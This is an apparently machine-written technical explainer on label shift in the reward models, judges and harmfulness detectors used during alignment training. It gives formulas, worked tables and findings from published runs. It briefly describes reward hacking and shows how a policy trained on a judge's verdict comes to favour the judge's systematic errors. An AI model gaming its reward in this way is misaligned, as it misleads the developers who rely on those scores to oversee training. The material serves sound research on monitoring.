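# Detecting and correcting label shift in the classifiers that guide alignment training

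## Classifiers in the training loop and the effect of a changed base rate

Label shift is a change in how common each class is in a stream of data, while the members of each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical model trained in August to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, using records in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the same model marks 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia has spread, but infected lungs look the same on an X-ray, so the model still detects the same fraction of sick patients and misclassifies the same fraction of healthy ones. However, the probabilities it gives for pneumonia are now too low, because it learned them when the disease was rare.

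Alignment training puts classifiers in a similar position. A laboratory adjusts a language model, called the policy, to behave more as people want. A second model, the auxiliary classifier, scores or labels the policy's outputs during training. Developers usually fit this classifier once, on outputs of an earlier model. Training then makes harmful outputs rarer, or correct answers more common. This intentionally changes the base rate of each class, which is the share of outputs that truly belong to it.

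### The training loop

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that its researchers described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human labelers first wrote examples of good responses, and ordinary supervised training on these produced an initial policy. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. After that the loop began:

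1. The policy receives a prompt and samples a response.
2. The reward model reads both and returns a single number.
3. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point.
4. The adjusted policy answers the next prompts, and the reward model now scores responses that differ a little from the last ones.

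In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a laboratory can collect rankings of the current policy's responses and fit a new reward model. OpenAI's researchers did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies, so the reward model had learned mainly from text generated before the reinforcement learning began.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model to supply preference labels that humans would otherwise provide. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. That model was given two responses and a written principle, and its probabilities for the two options became the training targets for a preference model (another name for a reward model). The rest of the pipeline was the same as in RLHF. The researchers generated the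 response pairs with the same model they used as the starting policy. They suspected that this would help because the policy's outputs would resemble the preference model's training data, "at least during early phases of RL". Nothing in the procedure maintains that resemblance later in training.

Recent training runs often sample a group of answers to each prompt and reward each answer by how far it beats the group's average. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model on mathematics this way, with 32 prompts and 8 answers per prompt at each of 100 steps. Their classifier was a large language model that estimated the probability that an answer was correct. They tuned those estimates on 1,024 labelled answers from four models other than the policy being trained, then kept the tuning fixed for the whole run.

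### Reward models, judges and detectors

A pairwise reward model, like OpenAI's, learns from comparisons between responses. The difference between two of its scores represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary and a single score is not a probability. OpenAI's researchers set the zero point by giving the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of zero. When Agnihotri and Kapoor mapped the scores of one pairwise model to the range from 0 to 1, the scores averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. Base rates matter for a pairwise model once someone sets a threshold and treats every response that scores above it as good.

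A judge or verifier answers a question about one output at a time, such as whether the final answer is correct. In mathematics and coding, a simple program can often check this against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric, which is a list of quality criteria, and have a language model assess each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that this method extends beyond checkable domains but depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), rubric-like criteria now appear in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy itself, rather than a frozen classifier, as the judge for tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging along with its answering, so the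 judge's error rates can change at every update, whether or not the base rate changes.

An attribute detector is a classifier that predicts whether an output has some property, such as harmfulness. One baseline in *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, converts the verdict of the safety classifier Qwen3Guard into a reward of plus or minus one and combines it with a reward for completing the task. Detectors can also be used to monitor training without contributing to the reward. For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to predict human harmfulness ratings from 0 to 4 and used it to track harmfulness across successive snapshots of each policy.

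Base rates can change a lot within a single training run. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a small judge raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643.

### Error rates and calibration

The confusion matrix of a detector that sorts outputs into harmful and harmless shows how often each true class receives each predicted class. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it lets through. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags the same share of harmful and harmless outputs and so carries no information.

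These quantities fix the relation between what the detector flags and what is really there. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives it for AI judges in this form:

share flagged = J × base rate + false-positive rate

The flagged share is thus a linear function of the base rate, with the false-positive rate as its intercept and J as its slope. When J is small, even a large change in the policy's behaviour barely changes the flagged share. Estimating the base rate from the flagged share then becomes unstable, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also notes.

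Many classifiers return a probability. Such a classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 belong to the class. *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) defines a common summary of miscalibration, the expected calibration error. With predictions grouped into bins by stated probability, this is the average gap between a bin's mean stated probability and its observed frequency, weighted by bin size. A classifier with a low error is not necessarily useful. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a classifier that gives every output the base rate as its score has an expected calibration error of zero. Even that calibration depends on the base rate staying the same, because a classifier that scores every output at 0.20 is miscalibrated once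 the base rate is no longer 20%.

A classifier's source is the set of outputs on which developers fitted or calibrated it, and its target is the set of outputs it scores now. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines a reward model's source as the joint distribution of prompts and responses in its training data, and its target as the current prompt distribution combined with the current policy's responses. The target therefore changes if either the prompts or the policy change.

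Under label shift, source and target differ only in their base rates. If x is an output and y its true class, the distribution of x given y is the same in both. Lipton and colleagues prove that any fixed classifier therefore keeps the same error rate within each class. The classifier's output depends only on x, so if harmful outputs come from the same distribution as before, it flags the same fraction of them, and likewise for harmless ones.

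Covariate shift is the opposite assumption, that the distribution of outputs changes but the probability of each label given a particular output does not. A score that matched this probability on the source remains correct on the target, but sensitivity and specificity may change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the drift of an RLHF policy as covariate shift. The derivation that follows assumes that training leaves error rates unchanged, but whether real training does so is an empirical question.

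### The prior-odds formula

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For an output x, it gives

odds that x is harmful = [P(x | harmful) ÷ P(x | harmless)] × [P(harmful) ÷ P(harmless)]

The left-hand bracket measures how much more typical x is of harmful outputs than of harmless ones. The right-hand bracket is the prior odds, meaning the odds of harm before anyone looks at x, and it depends only on the base rate. Write the equation once for the source and once for the target. Under label shift the left-hand bracket is identical in both, so it cancels when one equation is divided by the other, leaving

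new odds = old odds × (target prior odds ÷ source prior odds)

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the formula for any number of classes. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class case and stresses that it concerns true probabilities, regardless of how a classifier produced its estimates. The formula does not correct scores that were already wrong on the source.

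Correcting for label shift multiplies the odds for every output by the same factor. This adds a constant to every score on the log-odds scale and leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, but it changes their probabilities by different amounts. If the base rate of harm falls from 20% to 2%, the prior odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.0204, so the correction factor is 0.082. The true probability of harm is then 0.89 for an output with a score of 0.99, 0.25 for a score of 0.80, and 0.08 for a score of 0.50.

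In Agnihotri and Kapoor's two mathematics runs, the judge erred in opposite directions. They had calibrated it on a set of answers of which 36% were correct. In the main run, the policy was more accurate than that, starting at 72% on a held-out test, and the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. The second run used problems that the starting policy mostly failed. There, 17% of answers were correct, but the judge's average score was 28%. A judge whose scores still reflected the 36% base rate would err in these directions. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base rate, because wrong answers to hard problems may also look different from wrong answers to easy ones.

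### A harmfulness detector before and after training

In a constructed example, a harmfulness detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, so its Youden's J is 0.85. When the developers calibrate it, 20% of the policy's outputs are harmful. Training reduces this to 2%, but the detector's error rates do not change.

| Per 1,000 outputs | At calibration (source) | After training (target) |
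|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Harmless and flagged | 40 | 49 |
| All flagged | 220 (22%) | 67 (6.7%) |
| Flags that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Harmful among the unflagged | 20 of 780 (2.6%) | 2 of 933 (0.2%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The formula gives the same result. A flag is 18 times as likely on a harmful output as on a harmless one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). At calibration, the prior odds of harm are 0.25, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 × 0.25 = 4.5, a probability of 82%. After training, the prior odds are 0.0204, so the odds that a flag is right are 0.37, a probability of 27%.

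Training has succeeded, and nearly all the outputs left to flag are harmless. The detector itself is not at fault. Its overall accuracy even rises slightly, because harmless outputs are easier for it to classify and now make up a larger share of the total. A team that tracked only accuracy would see no reason to look further.

### Decisions that rest on these numbers

A classifier used as a reward affects the policy at every training step. If the reward penalizes every flagged output, 18% of the penalties fall on harmless outputs at calibration and 73% after training. The policy then learns mostly to avoid whatever triggers false positives, which might be frank discussion of a dangerous subject. A reward that depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt avoids this problem, because label shift doesn't change the order.

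The changed base rate affects data filters differently. A team that discards flagged outputs and reuses the rest as training data gets a cleaner set than before, with the harmful share falling from 2.6% to 0.2%. But nearly three quarters of the outputs it discards are now good.

The right threshold for acting on a probability depends on how bad each kind of error is. Elkan derives it by comparing expected losses. If missing a harmful output is four times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no loss, the best choice is to act whenever the probability of harm is at least 0.20. Suppose the detector also gives scores, calibrated on the source distribution. After training, an output that it scores at 0.20 has only a 2% probability of being harmful, so a team that keeps the old threshold intervenes far too often. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025)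 counts thresholds as part of the reward function and recommends recording them with the reward model.

Stopping rules and the choice of checkpoint often depend on classifier scores too. For one comparison in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score. In the constructed example, the detector flags 5% of harmless outputs, so the flagged share would still be 5% if the policy produced no harmful outputs. A rule to stop once the detector flags fewer than 5% of outputs would therefore take effect only through sampling noise.

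False positives also distort progress reports. The flagged share falls by about 70%, from 22% to 6.7%, while the rate of harmful outputs falls by 90%. Reading 6.7% as the rate of harm overstates it more than threefold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reversing the straight-line relation before publishing such a figure, by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by J. Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%, provided that the sensitivity and specificity measured on the source data still hold.

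## Deciding what kind of shift training has produced

The correction at the end of the harmfulness example relies on the shift being label shift. Other kinds of shift need different corrections. Developers know how they are training a policy and what they are rewarding, so they can often work out which kind of shift to expect before labeling any new outputs.

### Three kinds of shift

Two factorisations describe the joint distribution of outputs x and true classes y:

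P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves the factor beside it alone.

| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Harmful outputs become rarer but read as they did before |
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Answers become longer, and reviewers apply the same standard to them |
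| Changed labelling rule | P(y given x) | P(x) | Developers tighten a rubric, and answers that used to pass now fail |

Lipton and colleagues use an epidemic to show how assuming the wrong kind of shift misleads. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. Under covariate shift, more people may cough, but the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia stays the same. During a pneumonia epidemic, that probability rises because pneumonia causes a larger share of coughs.

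A changed labelling rule is often called concept drift. In alignment training, it can come from the people who supply labels or from an edit to a rubric or a judge's prompt, both of which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* treats as part of the reward function. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models each human preference as depending on the rater's state at the time. These states only add noise if they vary independently around a stable preference, but if they persistently differ from normal, the reward model learns a different preference.

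Unlabelled outputs give no sign of a change in the labelling rule. If the outputs look exactly as before, any method that uses only outputs must estimate that nothing has changed, as *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out. A simple check is to relabel a fixed set of old outputs. Because the text is identical, any systematic difference comes from the labelling. Rescoring the same outputs shows whether the classifier itself has changed, as it can when the policy is its own judge.

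### The causal direction

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) connect these shifts to cause and effect in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect is independent of how common each cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. For example, different species have different genetic sequences, but their cells splice them by much the same mechanism.

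We should expect covariate shift when a model predicts an effect from its cause, because the inputs may change but the mechanism that produces the label does not. If the model instead predicts a cause from its effect, we should expect label shift. Handwriting recognition is an example of the second case, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Medical diagnosis is another, because diseases cause symptoms.

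A policy writes its output before a reader, a test suite or a rubric determines the label, so the text causes the label. Covariate shift is therefore the natural default assumption for classifiers that score a policy's outputs.

A classifier can lose accuracy under covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model fitted to limited data may favour simple functions that work well only where the training inputs were common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly, so the best fit on the old policy's responses differs from the best fit on the new policy's. Even unlimited comparisons from the old policy would not remove this difference.

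There is also reason to doubt the default, because the independence assumption suits a natural process whose inputs vary for reasons unrelated to the labels. In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine which outputs become more common, so the change in P(x) depends on the labels. Similarly, if someone collects equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, the photographs of each animal look the same as before, but their proportions change. Lipton and colleagues list such unrepresentative class proportions among the situations where label shift applies. Training can produce label shift in the same way, provided that it filters outputs by their true label and nothing else.

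### What must stay fixed for the classifier

The text of an output sometimes fully determines its label, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem. P(y given x) is then always 0 or 1, and label shift and covariate shift can both hold, because making correct answers more common does not change whether any particular answer is correct.

The difference between label shift and covariate shift matters because a classifier reduces a whole text to a score or a verdict. Many different outputs score 0.8, and only some of them are correct. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, but the share of correct outputs among those scoring 0.8 changes because the class proportions change. Covariate shift alone can change both, because it can change the mix of texts that receive a given score.

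For a classifier that accepts or rejects outputs, two kinds of probability might stay fixed during training. One is the probability of each verdict given the truth, which is determined by the sensitivity and false-positive rate. The other is the probability of the truth given the verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that the first stays fixed because evaluators use the same judge and prompt for the calibration and test data. For this to hold, the outputs within each class must also be as easy to judge in the test data as in the calibration data. The paper allows for an extension in which error rates depend on features such as length or style.

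### Two ideal cases

Many training methods maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, give the well-known solution for a single prompt:

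new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Two outputs with equal rewards keep the same relative frequency. If the reward is 1 or 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by exp(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The effect on the classifier's error rates depends on what earns the reward.

The numbers in this example are invented. For one prompt, 30% of the starting policy's outputs are correct. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and β is 0.5, so exp(1/β) is 7.39. In case A, the reward is the true label, which might come from an exact answer checker, and the classifier only monitors the run. In case B, the reward is the classifier's predicted label.

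| | Start | Case A: reward the truth | Case B: reward the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 27.0% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Correct and rejected | 3.0% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect and accepted | 7.0% | 2.4% | 16.3% |
| Incorrect and rejected | 63.0% | 21.6% | 19.9% |
| **All correct** | **30%** | **76%** | **64%** |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.985 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
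| Correct, if accepted | 79% | 97% | 79% |
| Correct, if rejected | 4.5% | 26% | 4.5% |

Case A multiplies both kinds of correct output by the same factor. The odds of a correct output rise from 0.43 to 3.17, a probability of 76%, but the classifier still accepts nine in ten correct outputs. Nothing changes within the incorrect class either. This is exact label shift, so the prior-odds formula gives the right new probabilities.

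Case B multiplies the weight of every accepted output by 7.39, whether or not the output is correct. The odds of acceptance rise from 0.11 to 0.82 among incorrect outputs, which gives the false-positive rate of 0.45, and from 9 to 66.5 among correct outputs. Youden's J falls from 0.80 to 0.53 even though the classifier has not changed. But outputs with the same verdict all get the same factor, so 79% of accepted outputs are still correct. This is a very simple kind of covariate shift, since the change in an output's probability depends only on the verdict.

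The cases diverge further as the penalty weakens. Case A approaches a policy that is always correct. Case B can never exceed 79% correct, because in the limit the policy produces only accepted outputs and the false-positive rate approaches 1. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes this limit. It proves that discarding every output with a reward of 0 gives the full-reward distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. It also proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (which makes rewarded samples more probable step by step) converges to the closest such policy the model can represent, even without an explicit penalty.

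A similar result holds for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the ideal GRPO policy for a reward of 1 or 0, ignoring the usual limit on the size of each update. Each new policy is the reference policy multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward and the prompt's current success rate. Cases A and B therefore apply to idealised GRPO within a single prompt.

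### Random and systematic errors

Case B assumes that the classifier's errors are systematic. It either always accepts or always rejects a given incorrect output, so training can favour the ones it accepts. If errors are random, no incorrect output has an advantage over another.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors. In its model, an approach's chance of earning the reward depends only on whether it is correct. Training then moves towards correct answers when Youden's J is positive and away from them when it is negative. When J is positive, errors slow the improvement but do not limit how far it goes. The researchers tested this by adding artificial noise to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. As they had predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

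In the constructed example, an incorrect output would receive an average reward of 0.1 and a correct one 0.9. The KL-regularised optimum would multiply the odds of a correct output by exp(0.8/β), or 4.95, raising the share of correct outputs to 68%. The classifier's error rates would not change. Rewarding a classifier's verdict can therefore produce label shift, provided that the probability of an error depends only on the output's class.

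Language-model judges rarely meet this condition. Rad and colleagues note that labels from AI models can contain systematic biases. A judge that favours confident writing, for example, rewards confident errors every time. But a systematic bias does not always cause a rapid change. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, a frozen judge supplied the reward, and the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout the 50 steps.

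The same reasoning applies when one classifier supplies the reward and another only monitors. If their errors are independent within each class, training on the first leaves the error rates of the second unchanged. If they share a weakness, training makes outputs that both classifiers get wrong more common. Two judges built from the same language model are more likely to share a weakness than a judge and a program that runs tests.

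### Pooling prompts of unequal difficulty

Cases A and B describe a single prompt, but developers usually measure sensitivity and false-positive rates on data pooled from many prompts. Pooling can violate the label shift assumption even when the reward is the true label and training reaches the ideal optimum.

Suppose that half the prompts are easy, with 50% of outputs correct, and half are hard, with 10% correct. The average is 30%, as before. The classifier does worse on hard prompts, where its sensitivity is 0.70 and its false-positive rate is 0.15, than on easy prompts, where the rates are 0.94 and 0.01. Pooled over both groups, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.10.

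| | Start | After training on the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy prompts | 50% | 88% |
| Correct, hard prompts | 10% | 45% |
| Correct, all prompts | 30% | 67% |
| Correct outputs that come from hard prompts | 17% | 34% |
| Incorrect outputs that come from hard prompts | 64% | 82% |
| Pooled sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Pooled false-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.125 |

Training has multiplied the odds of success by 7.39 on every prompt. The classifier's error rates on each prompt are unchanged, but its pooled error rates have risen. Easy prompts supplied most of the correct outputs at the start but had less room to improve. Hard prompts now supply a larger share of both correct and incorrect outputs, so the classifier's weaker performance on them has more weight in the pooled rates.

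GRPO makes this effect less predictable because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. In Mroueh's analysis, an update multiplies the odds of success by a larger factor on prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. With β equal to 1, the first ideal update multiplies the odds by 7.4 on a prompt with a 50% success rate and by 28 on one with a 10% success rate.

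Some models of distribution shift allow for such groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) presents one called conditional probability shift, in which the probability of each label may change by a different amount for each value of some feature z, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given z and the label. In one of its examples, z is age, and the rate of a disease may change differently at each age while its symptoms at a given age stay the same. If z is the prompt, this model describes case A exactly.

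Sparse joint shift, from *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, also lets the distribution of z change. It would suit a run that moves on to harder prompts as the policy improves. The paper limits the shift to a few features because otherwise unlabelled data could not identify it. A training set may contain thousands of prompts with only a few outputs each, so z has to be coarser than the individual prompt, such as a topic or a difficulty band. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) permits this by defining the shift with any function of the input. Label shift then needs to hold only within each topic or band.

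Pooling does no harm if the classifier's error rates are the same on every prompt, or if training changes every prompt's success rate in a way that preserves the mix of prompts within each class. The first condition is easier to check, because developers can compare error rates across difficulty bands in their original calibration data.

### Where real training departs from the ideal cases

Real training runs often stop well short of the optimum, and many use no KL penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the ideal solution is still a reasonable approximation because training starts from the base policy and usually stays near it. But the relative proportions of outputs within each class can still change even when the policy stays near the base policy overall.

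Rad and colleagues find that GRPO without KL regularisation changes those proportions even if the reward is perfect. They group a policy's answers to one prompt into distinct approaches. A basic gradient update pushes each approach in proportion to how often the policy already uses it, so a common correct approach grows relative to a rarer one. In their equations, the correct approach that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones, while the incorrect approaches move towards equal shares. With KL regularisation, all correct approaches grow at the same rate and keep their proportions, as in case A.

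These changes affect a classifier whose errors depend on the approach. Suppose that its sensitivity is 0.95 on a standard method and 0.80 on an unusual one, and that the standard method is twice as common. Overall sensitivity is then 0.90, and it rises to 0.95 once the unusual method disappears. Suppose also that the classifier accepts a common mistake 5% of the time and a mistake one third as common 25% of the time, for a false-positive rate of 0.10. If the two mistakes become equally frequent, the rate rises to 0.15. Both rates change even though the classifier is the same and the reward never depended on its verdict.

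Self-distillation can narrow the range of correct outputs even at its optimum. In the version that Nicolicioiu and colleagues study, the policy learns to match the answers it would give if it could see a correct solution. This favours answers that resemble the solutions shown, which are usually of the most common type, so common correct answers gain more probability than unusual correct ones. In a simple test with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with any amount of KL regularisation kept both, while self-distillation collapsed onto one at every strength the researchers tried.

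Agnihotri and Kapoor's results are evidence that training on the true label can change more than the class proportions. In one run, an exact answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose by 4.75 percentage points, and the average response grew by 212 tokens (word fragments), from 837 to 1,049. In case A, the success rate rises on every problem and the answers within each class stay the same. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so under case A the average could have risen by at most 146 tokens, even if every newly correct answer had replaced an empty one and used the full limit. The policy must therefore have changed how it wrote answers within at least one class. This does not show that the judge's error rates changed, since longer answers may be just as easy to judge.

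The fixed quantities in case B also stay fixed only if the reward is exactly 1 or 0, whereas many reward models and detectors return a graded score. Suppose that one output in a thousand at the start of training is an incorrect answer containing a phrase that the classifier overrates, and that it earns a reward of 3 while other accepted outputs earn 1. With β at 0.5, the optimum multiplies the probability of such answers by 403 before rescaling, and they grow to 11% of all outputs. The share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 79% to 69% and the false-positive rate rises to 0.59, so a correction cannot rely on either one staying constant.

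A policy may also produce outputs that were too rare to appear in any calibration sample. The calibration data then contain no information about how the classifier treats them. This usually happens in reward hacking, where a policy learns to earn high rewards without doing what the developers wanted.

### Why the outputs alone cannot settle the question

In the constructed example, suppose a team knows the original error rates and sees that the classifier now accepts 70% of outputs. If the shift follows case A, 75% of outputs are correct, compared with only 57% in case B. The acceptance rate is compatible with both cases, so the team needs labels or an assumption about how training works.

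The same difficulty arises for classifiers with more than two verdicts. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* concludes that, in its setting, data without target labels cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Under stronger assumptions, unlabelled data can sometimes rule out pure label shift, but cannot confirm it. Knowing the reward is therefore useful evidence. A small labelled sample of current outputs gives a direct check, because the error rates would differ between cases A and B.

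### Pairwise reward models

A pairwise reward model has two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". If developers put the responses in random order, each class has a base rate of one half, no matter how good the policy has become. Because the base rate does not change, the prior-odds formula multiplies the odds by one.

The change is in the distribution of margins, the differences between the two scores in a pair. Suppose labelers prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 88% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2, and choose at random when both answers are correct or both are incorrect. When 30% of answers are correct, 42% of pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. Once 95% are correct, fewer than 10% of pairs do, and most margins are close to zero. A reward model that predicts every preference probability perfectly would agree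 with labelers on 66% of the original pairs but only 54% of the later ones. Falling agreement therefore does not by itself show that a reward model has become miscalibrated.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the shift as covariate shift. The importance weight for a pair of responses is the ratio of the pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The probability that labelers prefer one response to the other appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels as long as the labelling rule stays the same. Developers can therefore calculate the weight from the two policies without new labels and use it to reweight the old comparisons when refitting the reward model.

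Pairwise comparisons do have a base rate if the two sides of each pair have fixed identities. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates how often a particular model's responses beat those of randomly chosen opponents. That win rate is a base rate, and it rises if the model improves. Label-shift methods can apply to it if the judge's error rates stay the same.

A threshold on individual scores also creates a base rate, but it brings back the problem of pooling. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores can differ between prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore describe such scores as meaningful only within one prompt. A single threshold may be strict for some prompts and lenient for others, and its overall error rates then depend on which prompts supply most of each class.

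### Likely shifts by classifier and training method

The table below gives a starting assumption for each common arrangement. It assumes that the prompts stay the same during training.

| Classifier and training method | Likely kind of shift | What may stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector monitors a run rewarded by an exact checker, with KL regularisation | Label shift within each prompt | Error rates within a prompt or difficulty band |
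| Separate detector monitors fine-tuning on the policy's own outputs that passed an exact checker | Label shift within each prompt, with correct outputs replacing incorrect ones | Error rates within a prompt or difficulty band |
| Separate detector monitors GRPO with an exact checker and no KL regularisation | Label shift combined with changes inside each class | Error rates, if they do not depend on the approach |
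| Separate detector monitors self-distillation from correct solutions | Label shift combined with a narrower range of correct outputs | Error rates, if unusual answers are as easy to judge as common ones |
| Frozen judge or detector supplies an accept-or-reject reward and makes systematic errors | Covariate shift | The probability of each class given the verdict, until new kinds of output appear |
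| Frozen judge supplies the reward and makes errors at random within each class | Label shift within each prompt | Error rates within a prompt or difficulty band |
| Frozen classifier supplies a graded score as the reward | Covariate shift, with growth in whatever the classifier overrates | Possibly neither error rates nor the probability of a class given the verdict |
| Pairwise reward model scores pairs in random order | Covariate shift in the pairs | A base rate of one half, and labelers' preferences for any given pair |
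| Policy acts as its own judge | A changing classifier, alongside any shift in the outputs | Nothing without new checks |
| Developers edit the rubric, or raters change their standards | Changed labelling rule, alongside any shift in the outputs | Nothing without new labels |

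## What has been measured when a fixed classifier scores a changing model

Published training runs partly test these starting assumptions. Few researchers set out to test for label shift, so most of the evidence comes from figures reported for other reasons. Many papers report only a classifier's overall accuracy, or its average score alongside the true success rate.

### What each kind of figure can show

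Overall accuracy is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 is right about 78% of the time when 30% of outputs are correct, and 90% of the time when 80% are. Under label shift alone, its accuracy stays between 0.70 and 0.95. If accuracy falls below 0.70, the judge's error rate within at least one class has changed.

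Average scores are more informative. Under label shift, correct outputs keep the same average score, and so do incorrect ones. As long as correct outputs score higher on average, the overall average can rise only if the base rate, the share of outputs that are actually correct, also rises. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the overall average also changes by no more than the base rate does. An average score that rises while the base rate is flat or falling is therefore evidence against label shift, although pooling prompts of unequal difficulty can make this test less reliable.

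A third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It does not depend on the relative size of the two classes, so label shift leaves it unchanged.

### Reward models in RLHF

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) tested whether the difference between two preference-model scores predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. The difference predicted this very well for a preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident.

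These tests used data similar to the models' training data. When RLHF pushed scores much higher, the researchers found significant robustness failures. They cited these failures as a reason for online training, which uses fresh comparisons to keep the preference model up to date with the policy's current outputs. A changed base rate cannot explain the failures, because the base rate is always one half when pairs are randomly ordered.

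Meta routinely made such updates while developing *Llama 2* (2023). The team collected human comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train better reward models alongside five successive versions of the chat model. In each round, they sampled answers from the newest version and scored them with the best reward model then available. To test the scores, three annotators rated the quality of answers on a seven-point scale. The team judged the reward models well calibrated overall against these ratings.

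Meta's researchers also compared their reward model with a more general one, trained on public datasets, to check whether their own had drifted from human preferences. They saw no divergence and suggested that the regular updates to their model might be the reason. Because they updated it along with the policy, their result doesn't show how long a frozen reward model would have remained reliable.

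*Llama 2* reports that its reward models agreed with annotators most often when one response was "significantly better", and less often as the two responses became more alike. Training can make close pairs more common, so agreement can fall without the reward model becoming miscalibrated.

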